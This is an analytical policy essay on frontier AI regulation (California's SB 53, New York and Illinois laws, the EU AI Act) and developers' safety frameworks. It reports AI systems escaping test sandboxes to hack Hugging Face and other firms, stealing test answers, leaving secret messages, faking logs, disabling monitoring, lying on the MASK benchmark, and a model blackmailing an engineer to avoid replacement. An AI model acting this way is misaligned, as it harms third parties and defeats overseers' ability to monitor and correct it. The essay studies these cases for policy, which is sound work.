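The timing fits the liability explanation. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by departing from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI disputed the accusation, and about three months later it published a less specific framework for legal purposes. But the EU's power to impose fines was due to begin that August, which would have given OpenAI a reason to write such a document even without the accusation.

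The Preparedness Framework isn't especially rigid either. OpenAI can relax its safeguards in response to what other developers have released if this doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it says so publicly, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule the internal group that advises on safety. So the public shouldn't assume that all the firm promises are in the voluntary document and only loose ones are in the legal one.

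### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The clearest broken promise came from xAI, a laggard. On August 20, 2025, it published a framework with a numerical limit for loss of control. xAI would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it believes under pressure. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, according to company figures reported in the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

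xAI did not acknowledge any breach. It argued that the result was no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Yet in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company also noted that the model could serve as a general-purpose chat model. Gallagher objects that a model that writes and runs code by itself arguably creates more risk of losing control, and this is the better argument, because a programming agent that lies about its work can do damage before anyone reads its code.

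SB 53 wasn't yet law, so xAI broke only its own rule. If it had done the same thing in 2026 under the same framework, the attorney general would have had an unusually simple case, because 71.9 is clearly more than 50. But xAI would still have had a defense, because it had written in the framework that the expected benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", which could excuse almost anything. xAI issued a framework for SB 53 two days before the law took effect (xAI, 2025) and a newer one in June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

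This case suggests that precise promises don't always come from careful developers. xAI had a more precise numerical limit than most of its better-graded rivals, but the limit was very lax, allowing a model to lie nearly half the time. According to Gallagher, xAI later released a model called Grok 4.1 Thinking that scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. A law that enforces companies' own promises would allow that model but not an xAI model that scored 51 percent. It would also allow a rival's model that scored 90 percent if the rival had set no limit.

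### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta both updated their frameworks in April 2026. Google DeepMind's is fairly specific about security. It sets "critical capability levels" for the company's models and recommends protection against theft for each, using RAND's five-level scale. It recommends RAND's third level for a model that could substantially speed up AI research, and the fourth for one that could automate the research. It also sets earlier "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level.

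Google DeepMind releases a model outside the company only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body that is or whether it could stop a release that the company's executives wanted.

Meta, by contrast, specifies that its Chief AI Officer approves releases, with support from a Director of Alignment and Risk. For cyberattacks, Meta uses two sets of tests. A model that scores below the threshold on the simpler set counts as moderate risk at most, and any other model goes on to the harder set. But Meta discloses no such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and promises only a "combination of evaluations". The attorney general could therefore check Meta's promises about cyberattacks much more easily than its promises about chemical and biological weapons, even though a reviewer singled out these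 weapons as a severe threat.

Meta also considers only dangers it calls "net-new", meaning outcomes that nobody could bring about as described without general-purpose AI. This could exclude a model that makes an existing kind of attack much cheaper. METR recorded that Meta had promised in its earlier framework to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the danger. The leading developers have since retreated from pause promises, including this one.

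The table compares the frameworks that the reviewers graded. For Anthropic and OpenAI, these are voluntary policies, which are more detailed than the documents the two companies wrote to comply with the law.

| Framework | Thresholds | Consequence of crossing one | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 | Mostly descriptions of abilities | Safeguards Anthropic plans whatever its rivals do, plus recommendations for the industry | Chief executive, with a Responsible Scaling Officer |
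| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 | Mostly descriptions of abilities | Required types of safeguards; a halt to development at "Critical" | Company leaders, on the advice of a safety group |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Descriptions of abilities, with earlier alert thresholds | Recommended security level and a written safety case | An unspecified "governance function" |
| Meta: Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Test scores for cyberattacks; none disclosed for chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards that vary with the risk | Chief AI Officer |
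| xAI: Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Numerical limits for dishonesty and for biology and chemistry | No clear link to particular safeguards | Not stated |

A regulator who wanted to compare these companies would have trouble finding even one test with one passing score that all five had adopted.

### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's rules depend less on what a company promises, because the AI Act sets a standard that no provider can escape by writing a vague framework. Companies have still chosen different ways to show that they comply.

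Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's list of signatories from August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, saying that other parts were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions were overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

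These choices don't match the companies' safety grades. Mistral signed everything and came last in the index, while Meta signed nothing and came fourth. xAI accepted the chapter on the subject where its reputation is worst. Signing the safety chapter may have committed Mistral to little, since that chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Meta still has to show by other means that it complies with the whole act, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code and explain the differences. It also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and model access, because regulators will know less about how it works. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it must consider their commitments when it sets the size of a fine.

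It isn't obvious whether signatories or non-signatories have the easier time. A signatory gives the Commission a list of specific measures to hold it to, much as a detailed framework does in California. A company that doesn't sign has more freedom to argue about what the act means by "adequate" protection, but it has to win that argument without relying on the Code. Meta's lawyers may have thought that freedom was worth the extra paperwork.

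The Code also limits how vague a signatory can be. METR quotes a measure that requires a company to define "measurable" tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. The company must then justify the level of risk it accepts and allow a margin for error. OpenAI's published framework has no tiers for manipulation, so it may fall short of this measure unless the fuller version sent to the Commission includes them. The Commission can at least ask about the missing tiers, while California's attorney general has no comparable standard to cite.

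### How large the fines are for companies of different sizes

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, the company took in $1 million, the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, roughly every eight minutes. It also had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which a $1 million penalty would have increased by about 0.2%.

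The maximum fine is the same for every large frontier developer, so it is largest relative to revenue for the smallest of them. A company with just over $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every seventeen and a half hours. As a share of revenue, the fine is more than 130 times as large for that company as for Anthropic. Each later violation in New York or Illinois could cost $3 million, or about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

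A delay can cost more than the fine. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by only 1 percent, the company would lose about $1.8 million, at the third-quarter rate, for each day it held the model back. Even if the attorney general was certain to catch it, breaking its framework and paying the maximum fine for one violation would cost the company less than waiting one day to finish the tests it had promised.

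The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of annual turnover, which is about eleven days of revenue for any large company. If Anthropic earned $17 billion in each quarter of a year, its turnover would be $68 billion and its maximum EU fine would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum.

The EU's fine is a weaker deterrent for a fast-growing company, because the act uses turnover from the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A full year at that rate would have brought in $5.6 billion, and 3 percent of that is $168 million, less than one day's revenue at the 2026 rate. A slower-growing company like Google would not benefit in this way. Against a company like Anthropic, the Commission's power to restrict a model may be the more effective threat.

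### Flexible rules or independent standards

Supporters of SB 53 can answer that lawmakers left the frameworks flexible on purpose. Gallagher attributes this view to Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025. Ball argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, that engineers should take the lead, and that the law's lack of detailed instructions is arguably a strength.

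Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. To meet its own security standard, the company worked hard to protect model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems at once. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have made the company more secure overall. Anthropic could rewrite its policy once it noticed the problem, but if California had made the same standard law in 2023, every large developer might still be following it.

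Flexible laws are also easier to pass. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg Law that the companies SB 53 covers "are basically already doing these things" (*AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, 2025). Karnofsky has noticed that policymakers are much more willing to require what developers already do than what none of them has tried. On this view, a careful developer's voluntary practices show legislators what they can later require of everyone. That gives the developer a reason to keep doing more than the law requires, even if it leaves the details out of its legal framework.

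But Ball's argument supports flexible methods better than flexible limits. A company may know best how to test whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, but that doesn't mean it should decide how much help is too much, or whether a rival's behavior excuses a lower standard. These are judgments about how much danger the public should accept, and fast technical progress doesn't make the company that profits from a release better suited to make them.

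Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write the technical standards, and proposes that independent bodies do it. American accounting already works this way. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit with technical expertise, writes the rules, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it, and outside auditors check companies' accounts. An equivalent body for AI could choose the tests for dishonesty or for dangerous biological knowledge, and replace outdated ones without waiting for a legislature. If xAI and Anthropic had to use the same tests under the same conditions, neither could choose a vague framework, so a detailed one would no longer be a legal handicap.

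The comparison with accounting is limited, however, because accounting standards specify how a company calculates its profit but don't require it to make one. A board that standardized tests would make the companies' reports comparable, but each company could still release a model with terrible results unless somebody also set a passing score.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving this job to governments. A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better or cheaper methods. The government would oversee the regulators and could take away the license of any that failed. In principle, this combines Ball's flexibility with limits that companies don't set for themselves.

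Competition could also reward the most lenient regulator, since the companies would hire the regulators. Governments could counter this by watching results, but that is hard to do for catastrophes. A government can compare two airline regulators by counting the accidents under each. If no catastrophe has happened under either of two AI regulators, it can't easily tell whether they were careful or lucky. It would have to judge them by test results and near misses, so it would need good common tests before it could rely on the market.

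The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute is already developing ways for outsiders to audit AI companies. But an auditor needs a standard to audit against, and a safety standard needs a limit that a company can fail to meet. The governors of California and New York have so far kept such limits out of their states' laws.

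## What developers need not report, and who is criticized as a result

SB 53 requires developers to report very little of what goes wrong internally. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law defines these so narrowly that they probably didn't include the best-known case of an AI company losing control of its models. Critics therefore rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and a company that discloses a failure gives them evidence that a less open rival would withhold.

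### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent (an AI that carries out tasks with little human direction) had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. Without being told to, the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

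About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI later admitted it had missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before a security alert on June 27, and that they decided not to stop the test after the alert.

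### Whether the law required a report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

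The laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied it to the Hugging Face incident and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

Nobody died or was injured, so the incident doesn't count as a theft of weights or a loss of control under the law, even though OpenAI did lose control of its models. It comes closer to a catastrophic risk, which can include a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, but the known harm was far below the law's threshold.

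Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed what developers must report by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Arnold and Llerena object that the government and the public will already know about a disaster that kills dozens of people, so reports are most useful before anyone gets hurt.

That leaves deception, which has three conditions. One is that the model deceived its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had simply used every available means to solve the task. In late August, METR published an independent report. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is hard to describe as anything but deception, so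 the incident now seems more likely to meet this condition than it did in July.

The exclusion for evaluations is more disputed. SB 53 excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, which would mean that a developer rarely had to report anything its models did during a safety test. Arnold and Llerena's reading is better, because KQED's summary mentions only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and leaves out deception. OpenAI could still reply that a hacking test with the safeguards off invites a model to get around controls of every kind.

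Arnold and Llerena think the remaining condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little, and an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. But someone could argue that a much worse incident would begin the same way, with hundreds of agents attacking an outside company for days. The law doesn't define how large an increase is "material", so a company's lawyers could easily disagree.

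A developer has to report an incident only if it meets all three conditions. If each condition independently had a 70 percent chance of applying, the chance that all three applied would be about 34 percent. Developers often can't tell whether a model was being deceptive, or whether the danger has grown, until somebody has investigated, so the duty to report depends on facts that the report is supposed to help establish.

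California officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the hack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that lawmakers hadn't meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI developer. That describes the law fairly but doesn't explain why this incident fell outside it. Snow testified about two weeks before METR's findings about the faked logs became public.

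The state would have learned little from a report in any case. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, and the public would have had no right to see the report. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no comparable rule applies to a company whose models do the hacking.

### Who disclosed and who stayed silent

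When KQED published its article in late July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers didn't mean nothing had happened there. Within two months, the warning proved correct for Meta and Google.

Anthropic's main disclosure came on July 30. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to search the records of more than 141,000 test runs. It found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations, the earliest in April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the organizations had noticed. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, a company it had hired to help with testing, which had given the models access to the internet.

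Meta then announced on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's models had found their own way out of the test environment.

Google learned in late July that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May, but it didn't think it had to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed the hacks in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that Irregular ran this test too, and that Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems it entered.

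| Developer | Known targets | How the public learned of the developer's role | Named in reports of planned EU investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, plus accounts on other services | OpenAI announced it on July 21, after Hugging Face reported a break-in | Yes |
| Anthropic | Three organizations | Anthropic announced it on July 30 | Yes |
| Meta | One company | Meta announced it on August 5 | No |
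| Google | Three companies | The press reported it in September, and Google confirmed it | No |

These four companies also have the highest grades in the *AI Safety Index*. They are not necessarily the worst at containing their models, because the five lower-graded companies may have models that are too weak to escape, run fewer hacking tests, or have had incidents that they concealed or never noticed.

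A company can easily miss incidents. If each of Anthropic's three incidents took place in its own test run, a company that checked a random tenth of the same records would have had about a 73 percent chance of finding none of them. It could then have honestly told the public that it knew of no incidents.

Silence about incidents should reassure critics less when it comes from a secretive company. Suppose that critics think two companies are each 50 percent likely to have had an incident. The candid one would disclose an incident nine times in ten, and the secretive one would do so one time in ten. If neither discloses anything, the probability of an incident falls to about 9 percent for the candid company but only to about 47 percent for the secretive one, so critics have learned almost nothing about the company they had more reason to worry about.

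Companies that disclose some incidents may leave out others. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of the rest.

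OpenAI also limited what outsiders could examine. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, could study only an 18-day period ending on July 13, though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the two organizations agreed not to investigate how well the company had responded. OpenAI was more open than the law required, but it still controlled much of what critics could find out.

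### What followed for the companies that disclosed

On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues from other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They told the company to preserve its records and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show it could do so safely. None of the fifteen represented California, New York or Illinois. The attorneys general warned that OpenAI might have violated other laws, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

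Much of the letter relies on OpenAI's own announcement. The attorneys general quoted it to specify which records the company must keep and which tests it must stop. For example, they demanded records of any case in which the models had used login details found exposed online, a problem OpenAI had disclosed only six days earlier. But they also cited Hugging Face's technical report and a Reuters article based on inside sources, so OpenAI would probably have faced questions even if it had said less.

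The demand to stop testing could discourage careful work. Developers run hacking tests to learn whether a model has become dangerously capable, and a company that never runs them can't have one go wrong. But the attorneys general had good reason to object to a test that OpenAI had failed to contain, and they left OpenAI a way to resume testing.

Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena three weeks later, according to the office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California sued OpenAI on November 16 under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the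 state also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He is partly right, since at least three rivals had similar incidents. But California also alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings and misled the public about its safeguards. If that is true, the incidents at other companies don't excuse that conduct.

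In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report that the European Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report, says the office made the requests after judging the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December and could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

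Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The act exempts research, testing and development work on a model before its provider puts it on the market. The exemption fits OpenAI's research prototype well, because the company says it never intended to release the prototype. It fits the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less well, because OpenAI described only the prototype as "pre-release".

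The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the models reached real companies. The developers would answer that they never meant to test anything outside their own systems, and the act does seem to refer to deliberate trials. They may have another defense, because all the known break-ins happened before August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them.

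If the developers win this argument, European law will exempt the work they do on a model before its release. Arnold and Llerena expect companies' internal models to be more capable than their public ones and often to run with fewer safeguards. If they are right, the exemption would cover some of the most dangerous work a developer does.

The contrast between Anthropic and Google is the best evidence that candor brings a developer more scrutiny. Models from each company broke into three organizations during tests that involved Irregular. Anthropic searched its records and published the results within days, while Google said nothing publicly for weeks, until the press found out. Yet reports of the planned European investigations name Anthropic but not Google.

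The comparison isn't conclusive, because the Commission may have questioned Google privately and the break-ins may differ in ways that matter to a regulator. Meta also disclosed its incident voluntarily and doesn't appear in those reports, so disclosure doesn't automatically lead to an investigation. The attorneys general wrote only to OpenAI, four days after Anthropic's announcement, which suggests that they cared about how serious an incident was. Staying quiet may not protect companies from American regulators. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission is likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI "and other developers".

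The criticism has also not stopped companies from disclosing. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and Meta came forward a few days after Anthropic. OpenAI kept publishing unflattering findings after the attorneys general wrote to it. Companies have other reasons to be open, such as keeping the trust of customers and employees, or making a problem public before someone leaks it.

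Still, a company that discovers an incident next year will know what happened to these four. Suppose an incident it conceals has a one in five chance of becoming public. If the company cares only about expected damage, it will stay silent unless exposure would do more than five times as much damage as disclosure.

### Whether wider reporting would help

Legislators have proposed stronger laws since the incident, and OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety or security. The Hugging Face incident would easily qualify, and the break-ins at the other three companies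 probably would too. Arnold and Llerena would also apply the rules to models that a company uses only internally.

A rule like this would remove much of the penalty for candor. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. If every developer had to report, reporting an incident would no longer make a company look unusually troubled, and hiding one would be illegal. Google would not have been free to keep its incidents private.

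But a duty to report known incidents can't reveal those a developer never looked for. SB 53's deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring might go years without having to report one. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a company has an incentive to do risk assessments badly or skip them if it has to report only what they find and no rule sets a minimum standard for them. A reporting rule would work better if it also required developers to monitor their tests and search the records for escapes, as Anthropic did.

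Wider reporting would also cost more, because companies would have to write more reports and the state would need staff who could understand them. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events and a short initial notice when a full report would interfere with an emergency response. They would also let companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that officials could learn about problems without punishing the companies that found them.

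This would make companies more willing to report, but it would leave public critics with little to compare. If California's yearly summary, which will omit companies' names, recorded 60 escapes at five developers, critics couldn't tell whether each developer had 12 or one had 56 and the others had one each. To criticize any company by name, they would still need a leak, a lawsuit or a voluntary announcement, so the most open companies would continue to attract much of the criticism.

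Even an anonymous total would be useful, though. If the summary recorded 60 escapes and companies had announced only 20, critics would know that the public record was badly incomplete and would have less excuse for treating the companies in the news as the only ones with a problem. Officials who saw the names could also act against a company whose escapes the public had never heard about, if they had the power and the will.

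Arnold and Llerena don't want everything to stay confidential. They point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, helped the public understand the Hugging Face incident by discussing it openly. One compromise would be to keep a report confidential while the developer fixes the problem, then publish the developer's name and a summary that leaves out anything useful to an attacker. Companies would lose some of the protection of anonymity, but critics could compare them on more than their willingness to disclose incidents.

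Until lawmakers require something like this, critics can correct for some of the bias by asking all nine companies in the index whether they have searched their test records for escapes, how many records they checked and what they found. A company that refuses to answer deserves criticism for refusing, even if nobody can show that its models ever escaped.

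## Whether campaigning for a law requires citing particular developers' failures

California passed SB 53 without a scandal at any AI developer to prompt it. The bill's supporters did name companies, but mostly to praise them or quote their own warnings. California politicians proposed stricter rules in late 2026, after several companies' models had broken into other organizations' computers, which probably helped the case for those rules. So campaigners can win a modest law without criticizing particular developers, but a strict one may be harder to win that way.

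### Four ways to argue for a law

People who want a law on AI can argue for it:

- from incentives alone, by explaining why competition would push any developer to cut corners;
- from industry-wide evidence, such as signs that the most capable models are all becoming more dangerous;
- from a named failure, such as a promise that one company broke;
- from named good practice, by pointing to companies that already do what the law would require.

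The invented race between two developers is an argument from incentives. It can be made without accusing anyone, because it would apply to any two companies, but it can't show how much danger real companies are creating. Newsom wanted more than that when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe, but he rejected a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. Political pressure may have mattered more to him than missing evidence. Pho notes that eight of California's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening over the bill.

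The experts Newsom then appointed looked for evidence about the industry as a whole. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that lawmakers can rely on sound predictions as well as on harm that has already happened. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. They also wrote that, in the three months since their first draft, evidence had grown that models could help novices make weapons and that people could lose control of the models.

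Much of their evidence came from the companies. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

The Assembly analysis drew on similar material. It described how GPT-4, an OpenAI model, pretended to be a person with impaired vision so that a human would solve a CAPTCHA for it. It also described a test in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer who was about to replace it, after learning that he was having an affair. OpenAI and Anthropic had published these accounts themselves.

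None of this is an accusation of misconduct, and a developer that publishes such warnings is doing roughly what SB 53 later required. But the evidence about "the industry" was mostly about three developers, because researchers can only quote what companies publish. Bommasani and colleagues listed models from xAI and DeepSeek among the most capable of the time but quoted no similar warnings from either company.

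They also cited failures in other industries. Tobacco companies suppressed research on the harm their products did, and energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally. Bommasani and colleagues used both cases to argue for disclosure and independent checks, but said they did not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. Citing other industries lets a campaigner discuss corporate failure without blaming any AI developer, but a skeptic can accept the evidence about tobacco and still doubt that AI companies will behave the same way.

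In the press release announcing SB 53's transparency rules, Senator Scott Wiener cited good practice by particular companies. He listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as having voluntarily committed to safety testing, and presented the bill as a way to put such commitments into law. He also quoted the experts' remark that companies' own reporting revealed "concerning capability jumps", inserting "including OpenAI and Anthropic" in brackets. This was accurate, since the experts went on to quote both companies. The insertion suggests that Wiener's office thought readers would find the names more convincing than a general reference to "frontier AI companies".

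Praising companies singles them out too. xAI, Mistral and Z.ai had signed the same commitments at the Seoul summit, but Wiener left them off his list. Including them would have weakened his point, because a company that signs a commitment and does little to honor it doesn't show that a rule is workable. Praise can also go out of date. By mid-2026 all four companies on Wiener's list had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, so a campaigner who had held them up as models would have had to account for the change.

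As evidence for a law, good practice can only support rules that some company already follows, so it would be little use to a campaigner who wanted to stop every developer from doing something profitable. Opponents could also reply that a law is unnecessary because the companies are behaving well without one.

In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature credits major developers with making published safety frameworks an industry best practice, but says that not all developers report enough to protect the public. It names no companies, though most readers who follow the industry could guess which ones it had in mind.

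In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, compared powerful AI without safeguards to a car without seat belts or airbags, an argument that doesn't require naming a company. When Governor Hochul signed the act, she presented it as building on California's law, SB 53. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 had earlier cited New York's bill as a reason to consider adding outside audits. Once one state has passed a law, campaigners elsewhere can point to it and say less about how companies behave. Each new state law makes it easier to avoid naming developers, as long as campaigners are content with a similar law.

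### What SB 53 lost before it passed

Arguments that didn't involve blaming anyone were enough to pass SB 53, but not to keep its stricter parts. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

By the time of the July 2025 analysis, the bill's author had agreed to require yearly outside audits from 2030. Developers would also have had to report a loss of control that damaged someone's money or property, even if nobody was hurt. The final bill dropped both requirements. The reporting rule would probably have covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face a year after the analysis, because a company loses money when it has to investigate an intrusion and secure its systems.

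A named failure might have helped to save that clause. In the summer of 2025, supporters had no case like Hugging Face to cite and could only describe a hypothetical one. A legislator who wanted to limit reports to deaths and injuries therefore didn't have to explain why California shouldn't hear about an actual incident of that kind.

Legislators sometimes pass fairly demanding rules without a scandal, which is evidence against overstating the role of named failures. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, which contains the country's first audit requirement of this kind, on July 6, 2026, ten days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The European Union had also adopted an outside standard for model safety in 2024, without any comparable incident.

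### The proposals after July 2026

On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI laws. He named no developer in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), but he cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures and hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". He also cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with the help of AI.

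He asked the agencies to assess four changes by November 16:

1. Large frontier developers would have independent organizations working inside their offices to audit and evaluate them.
2. Outsiders would verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file.
3. Developers would need a working "kill switch" for their frontier models.
4. The definition of a critical safety incident would include a range of losses of control, "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers".

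The last of these is the clearest sign that particular failures influenced the content of a proposed rule. Newsom in effect asked for a definition to fit events that had already happened, so anyone drafting it would have to study what OpenAI's and the other companies' models did.

The agencies went further than he had asked. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. They also wanted the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown and to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that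 Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the Assure Act on December 7 and named a company in arguing for it. Her web page on the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), cites the "OpenAI-Hugging Face attack", which SB 53 may not have required anyone to report. She adds that the public knows about recent losses of control largely because companies chose to disclose them.

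Under the Assure Act, developers would have to report incidents like those of the summer within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, and its Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, notes that the bill would also cover more companies than SB 53. It defines a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so a well-funded startup with no revenue could no longer avoid the strictest rules.

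The table shows which developers the main documents named as part of the case for regulation.

| Document | Developers named | Reason for naming them |
|---|---|---|
| California Report, June 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Their own warnings about their models |
| Wiener's press release, July 2025 | Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Voluntary safety commitments |
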